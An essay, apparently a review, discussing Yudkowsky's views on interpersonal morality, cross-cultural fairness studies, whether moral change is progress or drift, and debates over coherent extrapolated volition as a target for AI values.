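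*Interpersonal Morality* also answers a cynical view of rights. The cynic says that if two monkeys want the same banana, one will get it and the other will "cry morality". Likewise, a mugger's victim can claim a right to keep his wallet, but the mugger can claim a right to take it. Yudkowsky replies that other people also have to decide what to do. A third person who sees the mugging will side with the victim, and a fourth will probably approve. Saying that someone has a right to keep their wallet means that third parties should help them keep it and that fourth parties should applaud the help.

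Yudkowsky's definition of a right uses the word "should" and relies on his wider theory to explain it. He doesn't offer it as a definition of "should" itself. If you travelled back to a time when nobody thought slavery was wrong, you should still help slaves escape, even though no one would applaud.

He thought that under this account a claim such as "Everyone has a right to be free from starvation!" made no sense, and asked whether the speaker was talking to nature. A commenter replied that the claim fits his definition, since it means that third parties should help people avoid starvation and fourth parties should applaud those who do. The commenter seems to be right, because the definition doesn't require a wrongdoer. A mugging victim has a right to his wallet even if no one could persuade the mugger, so people can have a right to food even though no one can persuade a drought. One can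 still deny that people have such a right, but that is an ordinary moral disagreement.

Yudkowsky builds morality between people out of what each individual should do, because groups don't always agree. If your society is divided, you still have to decide how to act, and following the majority doesn't remove your responsibility. He also thinks a brain is a more unified decision-maker than a group, because evolution shaped its parts to work together. For groups, by contrast, he points to the nearly equal numbers of boys and girls in maternity wards. A group designed to grow as fast as possible would have far more girls, since a few men can father many children.

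### Why people argue in general terms

Humans have probably argued in groups for hundreds of thousands of years, and Yudkowsky suggests that this shaped their moral instincts. If a man named Dennis shouts that he should get a whole pie because he is Dennis, he gives nobody else a reason to support him. Someone who says that everybody should get an equal share is more likely to win support, because the others can adopt the same principle. Yudkowsky suspects that people who could present their wishes as principles others could adopt left more descendants. Over time, humans would have come to feel that a moral claim should apply to everyone in a way others could accept, which philosophers call universalizability.

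This story is plausible, but Yudkowsky gives no direct evidence for it. It also explains why people phrase their demands as general principles better than why they would agree on those principles. Dennis could learn to say that food should go to whoever is hungriest, or to whoever saw it first, and pick the rule that gives him the most pie. The same ancestral arguments could have made humans good at finding principles that serve their own interests.

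Yudkowsky thinks universalizability works among humans to the extent that they share values, but fails for minds that don't share them. If a good moral argument had to persuade even a paperclip maximizer, there would be no good moral arguments. Universalizability itself would have to be rejected, since it wouldn't persuade the maximizer either. He therefore suggests requiring moral arguments to persuade all humans, but not nonhuman minds.

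As evidence that humans share a morality, Yudkowsky says that you can read a morality tale from an entirely different culture and work out what it is arguing for, even if you disagree. A commenter replied that biologists can also work out in detail what evolution favours, although we share no values with evolution. Understanding a moral argument is therefore weak evidence that it could persuade you.

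### Fairness across societies

Economists have tested people's sense of fairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, people in Western industrialised societies reject offers below 20% about half the time, and nearly always accept offers of 40% to 50%.

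Most of the early players were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, pointed out that similar results could reflect human nature or just the students' similar backgrounds. To find out, twelve field researchers in twelve countries had recruited people from 15 small-scale societies, including three foraging societies and six that practised slash-and-burn farming. The first results appeared in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Pure self-interest did not predict behaviour in any of the societies, but Henrich and colleagues also found much more variation between groups than in earlier studies. People cooperated more in societies where they traded more in markets and where cooperation brought greater benefits in daily life. The Machiguenga of Peru, whom Henrich had studied earlier, proposed less equal splits than Western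 players and rejected unfair offers less often.

It is hard to know how much of this variation is moral. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues that researchers have not clearly defined what these games measure or shown that the results are comparable between cultures. A low offer might reflect a different idea of fairness, or the player might have interpreted the situation differently. This uncertainty weakens the Machiguenga results as evidence against a shared morality, but it also weakens the evidence for one, because people in different societies might turn down money for different reasons.

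Children's reactions look more uniform. According to *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, children as young as four in every culture studied will give something up to reject a division that leaves them with less than someone else. Children begin to reject divisions that give them more later, at around age eight according to McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*. But Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, tested 120 Finnish children aged four to eight and found that even five-year-olds would rather throw away a reward than keep an unfair share.

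Children's early objection to getting less supports Yudkowsky's view less than their later refusal to get more would. A child who objects to getting less may only want more, as Dennis does, whereas a child who refuses to get more is applying a standard against their own interests. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* describes fairness as developing in a broadly similar way across cultures, though the age at which it appears varies, as does the preference for equal shares or rewarding merit. Two people who both care about fairness can therefore still disagree about who should get the pie.

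Yudkowsky would not be surprised by these differences or treat them as a refutation. He concedes in *Interpersonal Morality* that we can infer little from present agreement and disagreement about how far people would agree if they knew all the facts and had considered many more arguments. If people learned more, any dispute we see might end, and people who seem to agree now might turn out not to.

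This concession protects his premise from most of the evidence critics could bring against it, but it also prevents him from using widespread agreement as support. He is left mainly with the biological argument. It makes it likely that humans share their basic emotions, but gives much less reason to think that they feel them equally strongly or that their cultures teach them to value the same things. Better evidence would come from seeing what happens to people's moral views as they learn more, and the longest record of this is the history of moral change.

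## Whether moral change has a direction

Most people think morality has improved over history. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky lists changes that people commonly count as progress, including the end of slavery, votes for women, and the end of burning cats alive as public entertainment. He then takes up a challenge from Subhan, a character in one of his earlier dialogues. Subhan argues that if you measure progress only by how closely people agreed with you, the past will seem to improve as it nears the present even if morals changed at random.

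### A random walk that looks like progress

Suppose a society has ten moral questions, each with a yes-or-no answer. Once a generation, its members pick one question at random and toss a coin for the new answer, which may match the old one. The chance that a given question hasn't been picked in the last t generations is 0.9^t. If it hasn't been picked, its answer is the same as it was t generations ago. If it has, there is a 50% chance that the answer is the same. On average, then, people t generations ago agreed with the present on 5 + 5 × 0.9^t questions.

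On average, people today agree with those twenty generations back on 5.6 of the ten questions, with those ten generations back on 6.7, and with those five generations back on 8.0. They agree with themselves on all ten. A historian in this society would see a steady climb toward enlightenment, even though coin flips determined every answer. The formula also works forward, so people twenty generations from now will share only 5.6 of today's answers on average and will think the climb led to them.

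One reply is that we don't take ourselves to be the peak of morality, since we can imagine wiser descendants. Yudkowsky is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and he can easily picture a future civilization that calls them people and condemns us for how we treated them. But he doesn't think this proves that progress exists. He might still be wrong about what kind of change has been going on, since people in the coin-tossing society could imagine wiser descendants too.

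It doesn't help to pick something that has increased and call it progress. If moral progress means that people help each other more, a world where everyone helps all the time is the best possible world by definition. The computer scientist John McCarthy compared such a life to ants following each other in a circle. It is at least an open question whether that world would be an improvement, so we must have some idea of moral progress beyond helping. If progress instead consists of democracy, it is hard to see how people who didn't yet have the idea that democracy was good came to invent it, except by luck.

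Yudkowsky therefore wants evidence of a direction and an explanation of how people acquire an ideal they didn't have before. He supplies neither in this post, and he asks readers who already know his view not to share it for a day.

### Progress as a better approximation

Yudkowsky's answer has to be pieced together from his later posts. In *The Meaning of Right*, he holds that people's present values approximate their extrapolated ones. If so, earlier generations could have had worse approximations of the same extrapolated values. His usual example is slavery. He says that slaves' lives somehow went from having no value to having value, and he doubts that anyone in the earliest times even argued that slaves were better off enslaved. On his theory, people who thought they should enslave defeated enemies were mistaken, because their own morality already included the arguments that later changed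 minds.

The theory explains how people can reach a new ideal. The first democrats needed only minds that would find the arguments for democracy persuasive, not a prior belief in it. The theory also provides a standard other than present opinion. An answer key for the coin-tossing society would list the ten answers its people would give after hearing every argument. If the coins are fair, each generation matches the key on five questions on average, and there is no progress. If arguments bias the coins so that they land on the key's answer 60% of the time, the average rises toward six. That would be real progress, but nobody could observe it directly, because nobody has the key.

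Progress of this kind is possible as long as facts and arguments can change people's minds by standards they already hold, which few people would deny. It may still not have happened, and even if it has, people's extrapolated values may not all converge.

A critic can still complain that the standard favours whoever applies it. When a modern reader calls abolition progress, "progress" refers to the computation in the reader's own brain. If slavery is also wrong by a Roman slave-owner's computation, once someone works it out, then the Roman was wrong by his own standard, and the reader is not just congratulating himself. Otherwise, the Roman could call abolition a decline, and both would be speaking truly. A commenter named Nominull had suggested a test that avoids this problem. One moral state is an improvement on another if people in both would agree that it is better after hearing the arguments,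 though this can't be tested on people who have died.

Holden Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, answers a similar complaint. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after more learning and reflection. He compares this to taste in art, which he thinks is subjective but still worth cultivating. By moral progress he means the changes that a reader considers improvements, whether because of better reasoning or for some other good reason, and he expects most readers to include the growing acceptance of homosexuality. He says he simply has a deep disagreement with anyone who sees that change as random. This clarifies what believers in progress believe, but it gives a sceptic no reason to agree with them, since people in the coin-tossing society would feel just as sure about their latest toss.

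Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of Yudkowsky's ideas, gives a more useful criterion. Under this criterion, a moral change is a step in a valid direction if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. You can apply this to moral history by asking what caused each change, without knowing where the changes will lead.

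### What caused the changes

Paul Gowder, a commenter on the 2008 post, thought the case of slavery was clear, because Aristotle believed that some people were naturally suited to be slaves and we now know this is false. Another commenter replied that this wasn't the sort of progress Yudkowsky meant, because most people today don't think any fact about a person could make it right to enslave them. Their values have changed along with their beliefs. Many Romans had been slaves themselves, and freed slaves often went on to own slaves, so ignorance of what slavery was like can't fully explain why people accepted it.

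A question from a commenter named TGGP casts doubt on the idea that the Romans lacked arguments rather than facts. TGGP asked how many people had ever given up seriously wrong behaviour because of a good ethical argument, and suspected that Thomas Carlyle, a Victorian writer who defended slavery, would look at the modern world and regret having been too soft. Nobody can check this, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who says that the arguments against slavery would have moved the people who practised it.

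Other readers attributed moral change to wealth and technology. One thought that people had adapted their morals to past inventions and that future inventions could change those morals in a different direction. Slavery might return, for example, if someone invented perfect mind control. Another suggested that people had always had qualms about slavery but thought abolition impractical until they were rich enough to afford it. This second explanation fits Yudkowsky's view much better, since wealth only allowed people to act on a judgment they already partly held. A third reader pointed to the long decline in violent death, but people can kill less often without valuing life more.

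Philosophers have worked out such explanations in more detail. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that moral progress takes several forms, such as following sound rules more faithfully, reasoning better about morality, extending moral standing to those previously excluded, and ceasing to condemn harmless behaviour. They think people tend to become more inclusive when they are safe and prosperous, and more hostile to outsiders when disease or conflict threatens them, so gains can be lost when conditions get worse. Hanno Sauer is more confident that moral change has a direction. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that social mechanisms, combined with the right institutions, consistently push societies toward moral improvement.

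Both accounts address how a whole society comes to change, a part of the challenge that Yudkowsky's theory barely covers. His theory explains what would make a change an improvement, but not what leads people to hear the right arguments. If Buchanan and Powell are correct, it is also unclear whether the change they describe counts as progress on Yudkowsky's view. It would if safety gives people time to think. But safety may just trigger a more generous response, and then someone still has to show that this response is closer to human morality than the hostile one, since evolution supplied both.

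*Public Draft On Moral progress*, a LessWrong post, takes the harsher view that the last 250 years show value drift, not progress. Its writer likes many of the changes but doesn't trust the process behind them, just as you can be glad to have thumbs without wanting evolution to go on shaping humans. Someone had predicted that within four centuries most people would be vegetarians and see today's jails as brutal, and said this would confirm moral progress. The writer replied that a trend is no reason to let it decide your values. This seems right, since drift could produce the same trend. The writer also objected that they don't want to be a vegetarian now, which is a weaker objection because better arguments might correct that opinion.

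A commenter named Sebastian proposed telling drift from direction by taking moral judgments that have changed since some early date and counting how often they flipped along the way. A random walk should produce more flips than a process with a direction. In the coin-tossing society, each question has a 1 in 20 chance of changing in any generation. Over twenty generations, or roughly five centuries, between two and three of the ten questions would change at least twice. Over ten generations, fewer than one would. The test therefore needs a long record, and Sebastian recommended starting as early as possible.

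Another reader found a deeper flaw, which is that people may avoid going back to a view their society has rejected, whatever the reason it was rejected. Their morals could then change in an arbitrary direction with few reversals. Rare reversals would therefore be only weak evidence of progress, though frequent ones would be evidence against it.

### Whether extrapolation has one endpoint

If the order in which people hear arguments affects their conclusions, moral change could have a direction and still lead to different final views. Yudkowsky had already encountered this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is his proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. The AI should do so only where those wishes agree.

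Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict themselves. For example, someone who would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't has a muddled wish. Spread and muddle both weaken the case for the AI to act. He thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people toward a particular future, and that it should leave options open where humanity hasn't decided. He accepted that different reasonable ways of setting up the extrapolation might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and he didn't mind as long as each was a good place to live.

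An engineer can accept that, but it is harder to accept in a theory of what "right" means. If the Romans could have ended up for or against slavery depending on which arguments they heard first, then their morality didn't determine whether slavery was wrong, and abolition didn't correct a Roman mistake.

Commenters on *The Meaning of Right* complained that Yudkowsky had given no evidence of convergence. One imagined that Bob and Sally are both fully informed, but Bob wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible, while Sally wants to follow rules that everyone could will. Neither the theory nor the psychological unity of humankind rules this out.

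### Archimedes and the AI

The question of progress has practical consequences for CEV. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to run far enough to reveal which of our current practices we would later see as crimes, as people came to see slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He also worried about letting the programmers inspect the result and veto it, because Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there.

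In August 2008, a commenter named Roko said he would extrapolate only people whose outlook was fairly close to his own, perhaps a thousand to a million of them. Yudkowsky replied that Roko was far too confident in his own wisdom. He said a plan for AI should be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes had carried it out in ancient Syracuse. Archimedes might have thought the fate of humanity depended on whether the AI extrapolated Syracuse or Rome, which was attacking his city, but hardly anyone today could say how the two differed philosophically.

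The test is useful for exposing bad plans, such as building the programmer's own opinions into the machine, but it is less clear that CEV passes. We would judge whether the plan "turned out well" by our own morality, so the result would please us only if the extrapolated values of ancient people ended up near ours. Critics doubt that they would. Arbital also describes CEV as much too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at a highly capable AI.

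Habryka (2026) returned to the question on LessWrong, arguing in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that a future shaped by the extrapolated values of nearly any human, including people widely considered evil, would probably be full of flourishing beings. Rulers do many cruel things to keep power, and Habryka thought they would have little reason to do them once they were secure. He allowed that people's values might diverge radically as they reflected, and claimed only that most of the possible outcomes would be far better than an empty universe.

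Thane Ruthenis was not convinced, and expected that Putin controlling an advanced AI would be worse than extinction. Ruthenis argued that a zealot may at first want sinners to go to hell because God wants it, but that this wish can become a terminal value and outlast the belief in God. Kaj Sotala added that someone consumed by hatred might see that reflection could soften them, and choose a way of reflecting that preserved the hatred. Habryka thought few people would endorse such a compulsion once they had thought it through.

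A reply in May, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, focused on the order of events. If Hitler first gained perfect knowledge of economics and psychology, he might learn that Jews hadn't caused what he blamed on them, and stop hating them. If he first gained the power to change his own mind, he might fix his Nazi ideals so that no later discovery could remove them. One commenter objected that nobody gains anything by turning a means into an end, but that holds only if Hitler hated Jews solely because of his false beliefs. Another said that CEV is supposed to consider every order and act on what the results have in common. This would settle what an AI should do, but not which of the two Hitlers had worked out his morality correctly.

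The reply's guess was that between 5% and 50% of people would still value the suffering of others for its own sake. Commenters suggested about 1%, or below 5%. Nobody had data, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect it.

Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates everyone together, so a few cruel people would have little influence, but a cruel majority could have a lot. Arbital considers a case in which 90% of humanity, after any reasonable extrapolation, would approve of enslaving artificial people. It suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately from everyone else and letting the result veto the plan. This might stop a disaster, but it would also give the contributors' values special influence over the future, which is what Yudkowsky had warned Roko against.
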